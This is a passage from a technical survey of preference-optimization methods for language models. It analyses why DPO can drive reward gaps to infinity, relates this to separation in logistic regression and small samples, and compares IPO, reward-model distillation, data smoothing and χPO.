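Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of the argument for this setting. They assume that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every gap then diverges for any positive τ, and the losers' probabilities go to zero. The winners need only keep some probability, however small. Some policies that minimize the loss therefore almost always produce responses no annotator has seen.

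They show how training can reach such a policy in a toy model that gives each word a probability and ignores word order. If "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat", training makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely. After enough steps, the model almost always writes "cat cat cat", and the preferred sentence has almost no probability left. The usual description, that DPO becomes too confident in the winner, therefore understates the problem in some cases.

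The third premise also holds only if the policy can make each gap as large as fitting the data requires, which the limited policies studied by Gopalan and colleagues cannot always do. All the gaps can still grow without limit together if some change in the parameters favors every recorded winner over its loser, which is called separation.

### Whether training reaches the limit

The argument describes where the loss is lowest, but every real training run stops at a finite gap. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out the path for a single pair under idealized gradient descent. After a long training time t, the gap is about

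h ≈ (1/τ) log(τ²t).

Because the gap grows this slowly, doubling it takes roughly the square of the training time. The gap at any given time also depends on τ, so τ still limits how large the gap gets in a run of fixed length. Fisch and colleagues accept that τ can slow convergence to the degenerate policy but stress that it cannot change the policy to which training converges.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models a finite run by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient, τσ(−τh), falls below a tolerance s. Solving for the gap gives

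h = (1/τ) log(τ/s − 1)

when τ exceeds 2s, and no movement at all otherwise. Kruzhilov estimates s at about 0.0006 for one 4-billion-parameter model. With that tolerance, the final gap would be 51 at τ = 0.1, 7.4 at τ = 1 and 0.97 at τ = 10. In the last case, a policy that started from equal probabilities would favor the winner 73% of the time, although the table's limit is 100%.

The formula also implies that very weak regularization can keep the policy close to the reference, because τ also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov observed this with plain stochastic gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.54 per token at τ = 0.01 to 0.83 at τ = 0.002, as expected with a weaker penalty, but at still smaller values of τ the policy barely moved.

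Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking gradients slow it much less than they slow gradient descent. When a linear classifier can fit the data perfectly, gradient descent approaches its limiting classifier with an error that shrinks only like 1/log t, according to the summary of the theory in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026). *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam reaches its own limit in polynomial time for a broad class of decreasing learning rates. This probably helps explain why 18,000 steps were enough in the three-response experiment.

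Large gaps can also appear in language models. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane measured a gap of 1,540 after 2,000 steps of DPO with Adam at τ = 0.1. They describe the growth as logarithmic, but under their formula for a single pair, reaching this gap would take a training time of about 10⁶⁹. Adam and the parameters that pairs share must account for most of the gap. Contradictory labels restrained the growth in another experiment, where flipping 5% of the labels reduced the final gap from 1,041 to 114.

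Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb the overfitting, but choosing when to stop is difficult. In the toy model of Fisch and colleagues, the preferred response loses probability fastest when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect those pairs may leave the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more. The loss on held-out comparisons is also an unreliable guide to when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this loss only loosely tracks the quality of the responses the model writes.

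### The underfitted reward model

Two-stage training fits the same logistic loss to the same labels, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because developers underfit the reward model. The best-fitting rewards would be infinite, but regularization keeps the actual rewards moderate, so the KL penalty can hold the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

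They cite Christiano and colleagues, whose system restrained its rewards in several ways. It penalized large network weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. It also averaged several reward models and rescaled the rewards to a fixed standard deviation before reinforcement learning. Rescaling alone prevents very large reward gaps from reaching the policy at full size, because it fixes the spread of the rewards however large the fitted gaps become.

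None of these measures follows from having a separate reward model, though. Zhu and colleagues describe reward models for language whose loss on unseen comparisons rises after one pass through the data. Reward models can evidently overfit too, and developers can also stop DPO training after one pass as a precaution.

Fisch and colleagues defend a stronger version of the explanation. Any explicit reward model outputs finite numbers, so fitting a policy to its scores never requires a probability of exactly zero. They propose training the policy so that τh matches the reward model's score gap, by minimizing a squared error, without reinforcement learning. But a finite reward gap can still be far too large. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 20 changes the odds by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

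Fisch and colleagues' experiments on summaries of Reddit posts give the explanation limited support. Matching a reward model did about as well as DPO on ordinary data. It did better when they selected the training pairs so that length was a misleading sign of quality, and its advantage was greatest when they added a penalty for departing from the reference policy. If infinite gaps were the main problem, DPO should have done worse on the ordinary data as well. But they chose τ and the stopping point for each method on held-out data, which may have protected DPO from overfitting.

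### The equivalence of DPO and two-stage training

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training are equivalent. The equivalence holds whenever the logistic loss has a finite best-fitting reward, whether or not annotators follow Bradley–Terry, so it limits what their argument can show about that assumption.

The proof reuses the step in the DPO derivation that replaces r(y) − r(y') with τh(y, y'), which turns the Bradley–Terry loss into the DPO loss. Because every policy that gives each response positive probability is optimal for some reward, a reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss if and only if its optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss. The true preference probabilities enter both losses in the same way, so the proof needs no assumption about where they came from.

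The equivalence between DPO and two-stage training assumes that the policy can be any distribution, so the examples of limited policies given by Gopalan and colleagues do not contradict it. Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods differ when the reference policy is poor, but the difference they describe comes from one-sided labels, not from the quality of the reference policy. They compare two-stage training on a true, finite reward with DPO on labels that always favor the same response. DPO then widens the gap between the responses without limit, but a reward model fitted to those labels would do the same.

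When no finite fit exists, the proposition does not apply, but both methods have the same difficulty, since fitting a reward model to convergence also produces infinite gaps. Any difference in robustness must then come from how developers fit and restrain each model. DPO can use similar restraints. Barla and colleagues, for example, assume that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, and they restrict their theory to policies whose implied reward gaps are at most 2R. Under that limit h cannot exceed 2R/τ, so a larger τ again keeps the policy closer to the reference, even though the preference model is still Bradley–Terry.

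## Whether the model or the small sample causes the overfitting

Azar and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry assumption for DPO's infinite gaps, but in their three-response experiment each pair also has only one label. Either could be responsible. We can separate the two by comparing four cases, in which Bradley–Terry is true or false and each pair has unlimited labels or just one.

### The four cases

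The table shows these cases for three responses when annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Bradley–Terry is true in the first row and false in the other two.

| Preferences | Implied A–C reward gap, unlimited labels | Chance of infinite gaps, one label per pair |
|---|---|---|
| A over B 0.80, B over C 0.80, A over C 0.94 | 2.77 | 92% |
| A over B 0.80, B over C 0.80, A over C 0.80 | 1.94 | 84% |
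| A over B 0.67, B over C 0.67, C over A 0.67 | 0 | 67% |

With unlimited labels, every gap is finite as long as some annotators dissent, even where Bradley–Terry is false. Take a pair with preference p and a positive implied reward gap z. A fraction 1 − p of the labels favor the response with the lower implied reward, and each has a loss of log(1 + e^z), which is more than z. The pair's average loss is therefore more than (1 − p)z, so an infinite gap would mean an infinite loss. This holds whether or not any set of scores fits the preferences.

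With one label per pair, every outcome except a cycle gives infinite gaps. In these examples a cycle is least likely when Bradley–Terry is exactly true.

Zhu and colleagues prove a stronger result about small samples. If Bradley–Terry is true, and the responses and the comparison frequencies stay fixed, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as labels accumulate. But for every dataset size n above 500, there is a three-response problem in which Bradley–Terry is true and the excess loss exceeds any chosen number with probability at least 0.09. In this problem, on average, one comparison in the dataset involves the third response. About 37% of datasets contain exactly one such comparison, and in 27% of those the worse response wins, so its fitted score is infinitely higher than the better response's.

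Preference datasets grow similarly, because developers usually add new prompts and responses instead of relabeling old pairs. If every response had its own parameter, a dataset a hundred times larger would have the same share of infinite gaps.

Labeling each pair several times would help, though slowly for lopsided preferences. At a true preference of 0.8, a single label always makes the preference look certain, five labels are unanimous about 33% of the time, and ten about 11% of the time. Getting the chance of unanimous labels below 1% takes 21 labels at a true preference of 0.8 and 459 at 0.99.

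Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* against confusing a preference that is certain with a single person's vote. The optimal probability ratio is infinite when the preference is certain, but a developer who has only one person's vote needs a better estimate of the preference.

The remaining case against Bradley–Terry therefore concerns preferences that are truly certain. If no annotator ever dissents, more labels don't help, because no finite score gap gives a probability of 1. This can happen when a program does the labeling, for example by checking answers to arithmetic problems. In that case it may even be right for the wrong answer's probability to go to zero, but this is harder to defend when everyone agrees and little is at stake. Nearly everyone would choose a letter without a typo over the same letter with one,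 and Bradley–Terry turns that agreement into a far too large difference in reward, which more data would not correct.

### Separation in logistic regression

Statisticians knew about the one-label problem long before language models. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, studied when a logistic regression has a finite best fit. Suppose every patient who took more than 3 milligrams of a drug recovered and nobody else did. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so no finite coefficient fits best. This is called complete separation. UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* quotes Albert and Anderson's definition, which requires a vector that "correctly allocates all observations to their group".

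DPO is a logistic regression too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write each comparison as a row of data with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other possible response. The coefficients are the values of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], scaled by τ. Separation then means that some set of coefficients gives every recorded winner a higher value than its loser.

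Score gaps can be infinite even when some of the data is inconsistent. This happens whenever the responses can be split into two groups that were compared at least once, and one group won every comparison between them. Raising all the winning group's scores by the same amount then always lowers the loss. When only part of the data is consistent in this way, statisticians call it quasi-complete separation. The earlier example from Zhu and colleagues is of this kind, since only the pair that annotators compared once has an infinite gap.

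The usual remedies are to collect more data, remove the predictor that causes the separation, or add a penalty or prior that favors small coefficients. One common choice is David Firth's penalty, which for a single pair is equivalent to adding half a win to each side. One label then gives a fitted preference of 0.75 and an implied reward gap of 1.10, and five unanimous labels give 0.92 and 2.40. Both gaps are finite, so τ works as intended again. But the penalty can't supply the missing information, so after one label for the winner the fitted preference is 0.75 whether the true preference is 0.55 or 0.99.

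### What shared parameters change

A language model uses the same weights to answer all prompts, rather than a separate parameter for each response. Training on a label for one pair changes those shared weights, so the label is also evidence about similar pairs.

Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 80% of 60,000 comparisons, each with a different prompt and a single label. A model that could adjust only its preference for length would learn a finite gap of 1.386, because annotators chose the shorter response in the other 20%. It would in effect have 60,000 labels for one comparison. The gaps would become infinite only if the model could also use other details to identify the comparisons in which annotators chose the shorter response.

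A model with billions of parameters can usually fit every preference label. To a first approximation, each comparison constrains the parameters in one direction. If these directions are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, some change in the parameters fits them all. Sharing parameters across comparisons therefore delays separation in a large model but doesn't rule it out.

The exceptions also influence training disproportionately. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy ranks worse than the reference does, and that mislabeled pairs are likely to be among them. If the policy has learned an implied reward gap of 3 in favor of longer responses, a label that favors the shorter response gets about 20 times the weight of one that favors the longer.

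Overfitting also depends on the number of passes through the data. During the first pass, each update comes from a label the model hasn't trained on, so on average the update points in the direction that lowers the population loss. A single pass is therefore closer to training with unlimited labels than the dataset's size suggests. Repeated passes let the model fit the noise in individual labels.

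Zhu and colleagues give a related reason why stopping early works. If all scores start equal, the first gradient step moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the best response has about 460 more wins than losses after 1,000 comparisons. This step therefore puts it far ahead of the third response even if it loses their only comparison, whereas fitting to convergence would rank the third response higher.

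### Evidence from trained language models

Zhu and colleagues also tested language models in a setting where Bradley–Terry is true by construction. They scored pairs of chatbot responses with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and drew labels from those scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The loss on unseen comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Optimizing a policy against the trained reward model raised the policy's true reward at first, then lowered it after a few thousand steps. A wrong choice model cannot have caused these results, although the smaller models may not have been able to reproduce the large model's scores exactly.

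Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane measured very large gaps, and flipping a small share of the labels shrank them. This also fits the separation account.

Published models, however, are far from the limit. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On held-out pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO did so 42% of the time, or 54% after adjusting for length. Given the annotators' vote shares, a policy that minimized the DPO loss exactly would typically reach 98–99%. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects the order of pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly, and that accuracy stays low even on training data, where infinite gaps would put every pair in the right order.

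The reference policy explains much of the shortfall. Suppose it gives the preferred response e⁵⁰ times less probability than the rejected one, which can happen if the preferred response is a few dozen tokens longer. At τ = 0.1, reversing that order requires an implied reward gap above 5. The loss on the pair must then fall from 0.693 to below 0.007, and most training runs stop well before that.

Even so, quality can decline long before the gaps become extreme. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of τ. They compared DPO with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap, and with SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference, the win rate first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. A curve that earlier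 researchers had fitted to two-stage training described the results well:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula means little, but both methods of training evidently show the same rise and fall.

IPO did better than DPO. At the same τ, it generally stayed closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. This agrees with Azar and colleagues' prediction. SLiC's results fit their explanation less well. Its loss on a pair is zero once the implied reward gap reaches 1, so it does not reward an infinite gap, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. Unlike both, IPO also shrinks a gap that overshoots the target, which may matter more than not rewarding an infinite gap.

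The timing of the decline is also hard to reconcile with small-sample overfitting. With weak regularization, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, when the model had trained on each comparison at most once, so the decline probably didn't come from memorizing individual labels.

Rafailov and colleagues offer another explanation, that comparisons don't determine how much probability a policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two labels, one preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The best gap between the first two is zero, which is finite and reasonable. But a policy that gives each of them half the probability has the same loss as one that almost always produces the third response and splits the remaining probability evenly between them. Neither more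 labels for the first pair nor a different link function would help. In a small simulated task with one comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Falling probabilities of preferred responses are therefore weak evidence of infinite gaps, and they are also partly unavoidable. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble samples from π_ref. The average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over samples from π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once π differs from π_ref. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first rose as this average fell, and they declined only after it had fallen far enough. Chen and colleagues found a similar turning point. Early in training, win rates rose along with the share of correctly ordered pairs,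 but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference.

### Remedies that keep Bradley–Terry

If small samples and poor coverage cause much of the damage, developers could keep the Bradley–Terry model and estimate the rewards more carefully. Fisch and colleagues do this with distillation, the method described earlier, which fits the policy to a reward model's scores. The response pairs for distillation need no labels, so the policy can train on many more pairs than annotators could compare. If the pairs cover every possible response, the result is the policy that reinforcement learning with that reward would ideally reach.

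Bias in the training data passes through the reward model to the policy, so Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of reward models. They built training sets of 30,000 summary comparisons in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. They then trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases and trained the policy to match whichever one it was already closest to, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They scored the results with a separate reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. On ordinary helpfulness data the advantage was small. The ensemble version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

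Finite gaps alone probably don't explain these gains. Fisch and colleagues also tested DPO with an added penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which gives it a finite optimum in a simplified analysis. It did no better than the distilled versions. IPO also has a finite optimum, and it did worse than the distilled versions when the length bias was misleading. The distilled versions more likely did well because a separate reward model generalizes better from the same labels.

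Zhu and colleagues instead change the labels during training. Their method, iterative data smoothing, starts with ordinary labels of 0 or 1. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − λ) × old label + λ × predicted preference,

where λ controls how fast the labels change. For a pair with many comparisons, the scores move faster than the labels, so the prediction approaches the observed share of wins. For a rare pair the labels move first. They drift towards 0.5 before the score gap has grown much, and the gap stays near zero.

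In the test with labels from the 6-billion-parameter model, the loss on unseen comparisons kept falling under data smoothing, and the policies kept improving. But the method still depends on when training stops. In the theoretical version, training settles only when every pair has a gap of zero and a label of 0.5, so a run that continued forever would lose the preferences entirely. In the language model experiments, Zhu and colleagues also returned after each pass to the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate validation data.

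Houliston and colleagues use an ensemble of reward models to find uncertain responses and shrink DPO's updates on them. This improved the overall performance of GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. But the correction multiplies each implied reward by a finite factor, so under separation it only slows the growth of the reward gaps and doesn't stop it.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak. Its method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence to that penalty. If w is the policy ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the implied reward is τ log w plus a constant under the KL penalty alone, and τ(w + log w) plus a constant with the added term. The rest of the DPO loss, including the logistic link, stays the same. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/τ at most,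 compared with e^(R/τ) under KL alone. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, these factors are 11 and about 22,000.

Their main example shows why this matters when data are scarce. The reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a decent response with reward 0.5, probability 0.005 to each of two rare responses, and the remaining 0.49 to a response with reward 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the developer doesn't know which. With 100 comparisons drawn from the reference policy, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response ever appears. The fitted reward model may then favor the wrong one.

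If that happens at τ = 0.1, DPO gives the bad rare response 60% of the probability, and average reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. With the same mistaken reward model, χPO gives that response 3%, and average reward rises to 0.47. The Bradley–Terry assumption holds here and every gap is finite, so neither a wrong choice model nor separation explains DPO's failure. Raising τ to 0.2 would help DPO, because the decent response would then keep 83% of the probability. Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which no value of τ gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

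Huang and colleagues' general theorem compares χPO with any other policy. The number of comparisons χPO needs to do nearly as well as that policy depends on how well the data cover that policy's responses, while DPO's requirement depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The guarantee also contains the factor e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R = 5. The new penalty alone does not prevent separation, because log w still goes to minus infinity as the losing response's probability approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prevent this by clipping the implied reward gap at 2R, so a pair stops affecting training once its gap exceeds that limit.

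In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep this design but replace the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. A single wrong label can then add at most 1 to the loss, and they prove that the method tolerates randomly flipped labels. Without clipping, the best gap for a unanimous pair would still be infinite, though under gradient descent the gap would grow only about half as fast as with the logarithmic loss.

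The guarantee for χPO relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which may contain cycles, no method can guarantee a near-optimal policy when the data cover only that policy well. Their version of χPO for general preferences needs broader coverage, so dropping Bradley–Terry makes the shortage of data harder to overcome.

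## IPO and its bounded objective

Azar and colleagues avoid DPO's infinite gaps by changing what the policy maximizes. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds of a preference, which have no upper limit, with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. Like DPO, it trains directly on recorded comparisons, without a reward model. It also still reduces each response to one number, and when the data are complete, it ranks responses in the same order as DPO.

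### The general objective

Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives. Take any function Ψ that never decreases as the preference probability rises, and look for the policy that maximizes

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π and its opponent y' comes from the fixed comparison distribution μ. The average of Ψ over opponents acts as a reward, so the solution has the same form as before:

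π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ), with g(y) = E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] over opponents y' from μ.

If Ψ is the log-odds function and Bradley–Terry holds, the objective is average log-odds minus the KL penalty, the same objective that DPO and two-stage training maximize.

IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, which gives the method its name. The reward g(y) is then the average win rate B(y), the probability that y beats an opponent from μ. Since B(y) lies between 0 and 1, the optimal log-ratio gap,

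h(y, y') = [B(y) − B(y')]/τ,

can never exceed 1/τ. A larger τ therefore always keeps the policy closer to the reference, even if every annotator agrees. The identity also answers the complaint about log-odds, because raising a preference from 0.98 to 0.99 now adds exactly as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

### Deriving the squared loss

A developer could estimate the average win rates and maximize them with reinforcement learning, but this would be costly. Azar and colleagues look for a loss that needs only the recorded labels. The optimal policy satisfies the equation for h on every pair, so it minimizes

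E[(h(y, y') − [B(y) − B(y')]/τ)²],

with both responses drawn from μ. The developer does not know B but does have a label I for each pair, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues put the label in place of the difference in win rates:

E[(h(y, y') − I/τ)²].

The two losses differ only by a constant if y and y' are independent draws from μ. This holds even though, for two equally good responses, the difference in win rates is 0 while the label averages one half.

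To see why, write u(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'). Both expanded squares contain the same h², and the squared targets do not depend on the policy. Only the products of h with the targets can differ. For a fixed y, the label averages B(y) over opponents. For a fixed y', it averages 1 − B(y'). So

E[h I] = E[u(y) B(y)] − E[u(y') (1 − B(y'))] = E[u(y) (2B(y) − 1)],

where the last step uses the fact that y and y' have the same distribution. With the true win rates, the product is

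E[h (B(y) − B(y'))] = 2E[u(y) B(y)] − 2E[u(y)] E[B(y)].

Every comparison has one winner, so B averages one half over μ, and this is again E[u(y) (2B(y) − 1)].

Each recorded comparison supplies two terms: y_w against y_l with a label of 1, and y_l against y_w with a label of 0. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of h, so the two terms average to

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

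Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

L = E[(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²].

The loss pulls the gap of every recorded pair towards 1/(2τ), whether the gap is above or below that value. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that this discourages the policy's probability ratios from moving far from the reference policy's, whereas minimizing DPO's empirical loss does not.

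The derivation relies twice on y and y' being independent. Independence makes the label average to B(y) for a given y, and it lets E[u(y) B(y')] factor into E[u(y)] E[B(y')]. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's violates this assumption.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. If μ is uniform, all three average win rates are one half, so the reference policy maximizes IPO's objective. But if annotators never compare A with C, IPO's loss is lowest when h is 1/(6τ) for A over B and for B over C. Then h is 1/(3τ) for A over C, so the policy favors A, although two-thirds of annotators would prefer C. DPO makes the same mistake on these data, with larger gaps.

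### Certain preferences under IPO

Azar and colleagues' simplest example has two responses, and everyone prefers the first. Both μ and the reference policy are uniform. Half of the first response's opponents are copies of itself, which it beats with probability one half, so its average win rate is 3/4 and the other's is 1/4. The optimal gap between their log-probabilities is 1/(2τ), which gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)). That probability is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Under DPO it is 100% in all three cases.

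If annotators disagree about a pair, their labels push the gap h in opposite directions, and the best gap satisfies τh = p − ½. The table compares this gap with DPO's implied reward gap.

| Preference p | τh under DPO | τh under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

The same τ therefore has a different effect in IPO than in DPO. Near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as the probability, so IPO needs about a quarter of DPO's τ to produce the same gap. It needs an even smaller τ when preferences are lopsided.

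*C2-DPO* (2025) describes IPO as a classifier with softened labels. The winner's label is σ(½), or about 0.62, instead of 1, and the loss is the squared error in log-odds. DPO could also keep its reward gaps finite, without giving up its logistic loss, by training on the same softened labels. At a true preference of 0.8, these labels average 0.573, so DPO's implied reward gap would be 0.296, almost the same as IPO's 0.30.

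The three-response experiment shows how IPO combines several labels. The data say that A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. At τ = 1, the loss asks for a gap of 0.5 on each pair, but if the first two gaps were both 0.5, the gap between A and C would have to be 1. The best compromise is 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. With a uniform reference policy, A's probability is

e^(1/3) / (e^(1/3) + 1 + e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.45,

and B and C get 0.32 and 0.23. A's probability is 0.34 at τ = 10 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1. These results come from only three labels, so IPO still has no way of knowing whether A is really better. It simply lets the developer decide how much to trust them.

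### What IPO still assumes

Azar and colleagues say that IPO does not assume that scores for individual responses can replace pairwise preferences, and this is true of its objective. Average win rates are defined for any preferences, including cyclic ones, and when responses are sampled independently, minimizing the squared loss gives the policy that maximizes the average win rate minus the KL penalty.

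The policy, however, has only one probability for each response, so h is always a difference between two scores. IPO fits those scores to the preferences by least squares. Any set of preferences splits into two parts:

p(y ≻ y') − ½ = [B(y) − B(y')] + c(y, y').

For each response y, the remainder c averages to zero over opponents from μ. This makes it uncorrelated with every possible score difference, so it has no effect on the trained policy. A pure cycle consists only of this remainder, so IPO stays at the reference policy. Wills and colleagues do the same decomposition on the log-odds scale.

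The remainder is zero only if each preference probability equals one half plus a difference of scores, which is in effect a linear link function. Bradley–Terry preferences generally don't satisfy this, so IPO's gaps can depend on the choice of opponents even when DPO's don't.

Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, 80% of annotators prefer A to B, and 99% prefer B to a poor response C. If μ contains only A and B, their average win rates differ by 0.30, and at τ = 0.1 IPO raises the odds of A over B by a factor of 20. If C instead makes up 90% of μ and A and B split the rest equally, the factor falls to about 1.4, because A and B both almost always beat C and their win rates differ by only 0.037. DPO's factor is about a million in both cases because it recovers the true scores regardless of which opponents are in the data.

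When Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, μ can change the ranking as well. In the cycle of 2/3 preferences, suppose μ is half C, a quarter A, and a quarter B. B then has the highest average win rate, 0.54, because it beats C two-thirds of the time. The offline method keeps μ fixed while the policy changes; an online version in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* updates the opponents too.

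### Why both losses produce the same ranking

DPO is just as sensitive to μ when Bradley–Terry fails, because its scores also follow the average win rate. The optimal gap gives IPO's ranking directly, since h(y, y') is positive exactly when B(y) > B(y').

For DPO, let s(y) = τu(y) be the implied reward. The derivative of the population loss with respect to s(y) is proportional to the response's predicted win rate minus its actual one. At the minimum the two must be equal:

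B(y) = E[σ(s(y) − s(y'))], averaging over opponents y' from μ.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so the response with the higher average win rate always has the higher score. The proof requires independent draws from μ and a finite best fit, but not Bradley–Terry. Uniform comparisons of every pair satisfy the sampling condition.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for uniform comparisons. They add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a finite fit even when the labels are unanimous. They focus on hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but the model does not observe, such as the annotator's income. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students,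 so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Switching to IPO would not correct this, because IPO ranks responses by the same average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the same link between Bradley–Terry scores and win rates when some responses are compared more often than others, provided that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena does not sample this way, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

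These results concern how much training raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy is far from uniform, the final probabilities can still be in a different order, because the sizes of the gaps then matter.

### The four-response table

This result conflicts with Azar and colleagues' four-response experiment, in which they report that at τ = 0.1 DPO picks the first response and IPO the fourth. Both methods start from a uniform reference policy. The average win rates follow from the rows of their table, which includes a cycle among the first three responses:

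| Response | Preference over responses 1 to 4 | Average win rate | DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.99, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.99/4 = 0.4975 | −0.02 |
| Second | 0.01, 0.50, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.51/4 = 0.3775 | −0.54 |
| Third | 0.75, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.75/4 = 0.4375 | −0.28 |
| Fourth | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 | 2.75/4 = 0.6875 | 0.83 |

The last column minimizes the DPO population loss when annotators compare all pairs equally often. As a check, the scores predict that the first response beats the second, third and fourth with probabilities 0.63, 0.56 and 0.30, which add up to 1.49. The actual preferences, 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25, have the same sum.

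Both losses rank the fourth response first. At τ = 0.1, DPO should give it more than 99.9% of the probability, while IPO should give it 78% and the first response 12%. DPO reportedly chose the first response, which does not follow from the population loss.

Unusual data could produce that mistaken choice, but they would produce it under IPO too. If annotators never compared the first response with the third or fourth, both losses would rank it first because it easily beat the second. With one label per pair, the first response has a 6% chance of winning all three of its comparisons, and both methods would then choose it. The experiment does show that DPO's policy is much more concentrated than IPO's at the same τ.

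### Responses that never appear in the data

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum if μ, the reference policy and the candidate policies all cover the same responses. Under these conditions, the loss is a quadratic function of the policy's scores, and it stays constant only when all the scores change by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. Their appendix shows that the minimum is no longer unique if μ covers only two of three responses, because the loss does not determine the third response's probability.

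Yet the dataset printed in the IPO paper for its last three-response experiment contains only two labels, A over B and B over A, so C never appears. The paper reports that DPO drives the probability of the response without a win to zero at every τ, while IPO reduces it gradually, depending on τ. The printed labels cannot produce these results because, as the paper's appendix implies, neither loss has any gradient for the parameter that controls C.

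The printed dataset may be missing a label. If A also beat C once, the DPO loss would push C's probability to zero at every τ. IPO would give C a probability of 1/(1 + 2e^(1/(2τ))), which is 23% at τ = 1 and approaches one-third as τ grows. But C would then have lost its only comparison, which is the separation problem again. IPO does not prevent the probability of a response from falling to zero if that response was never compared.

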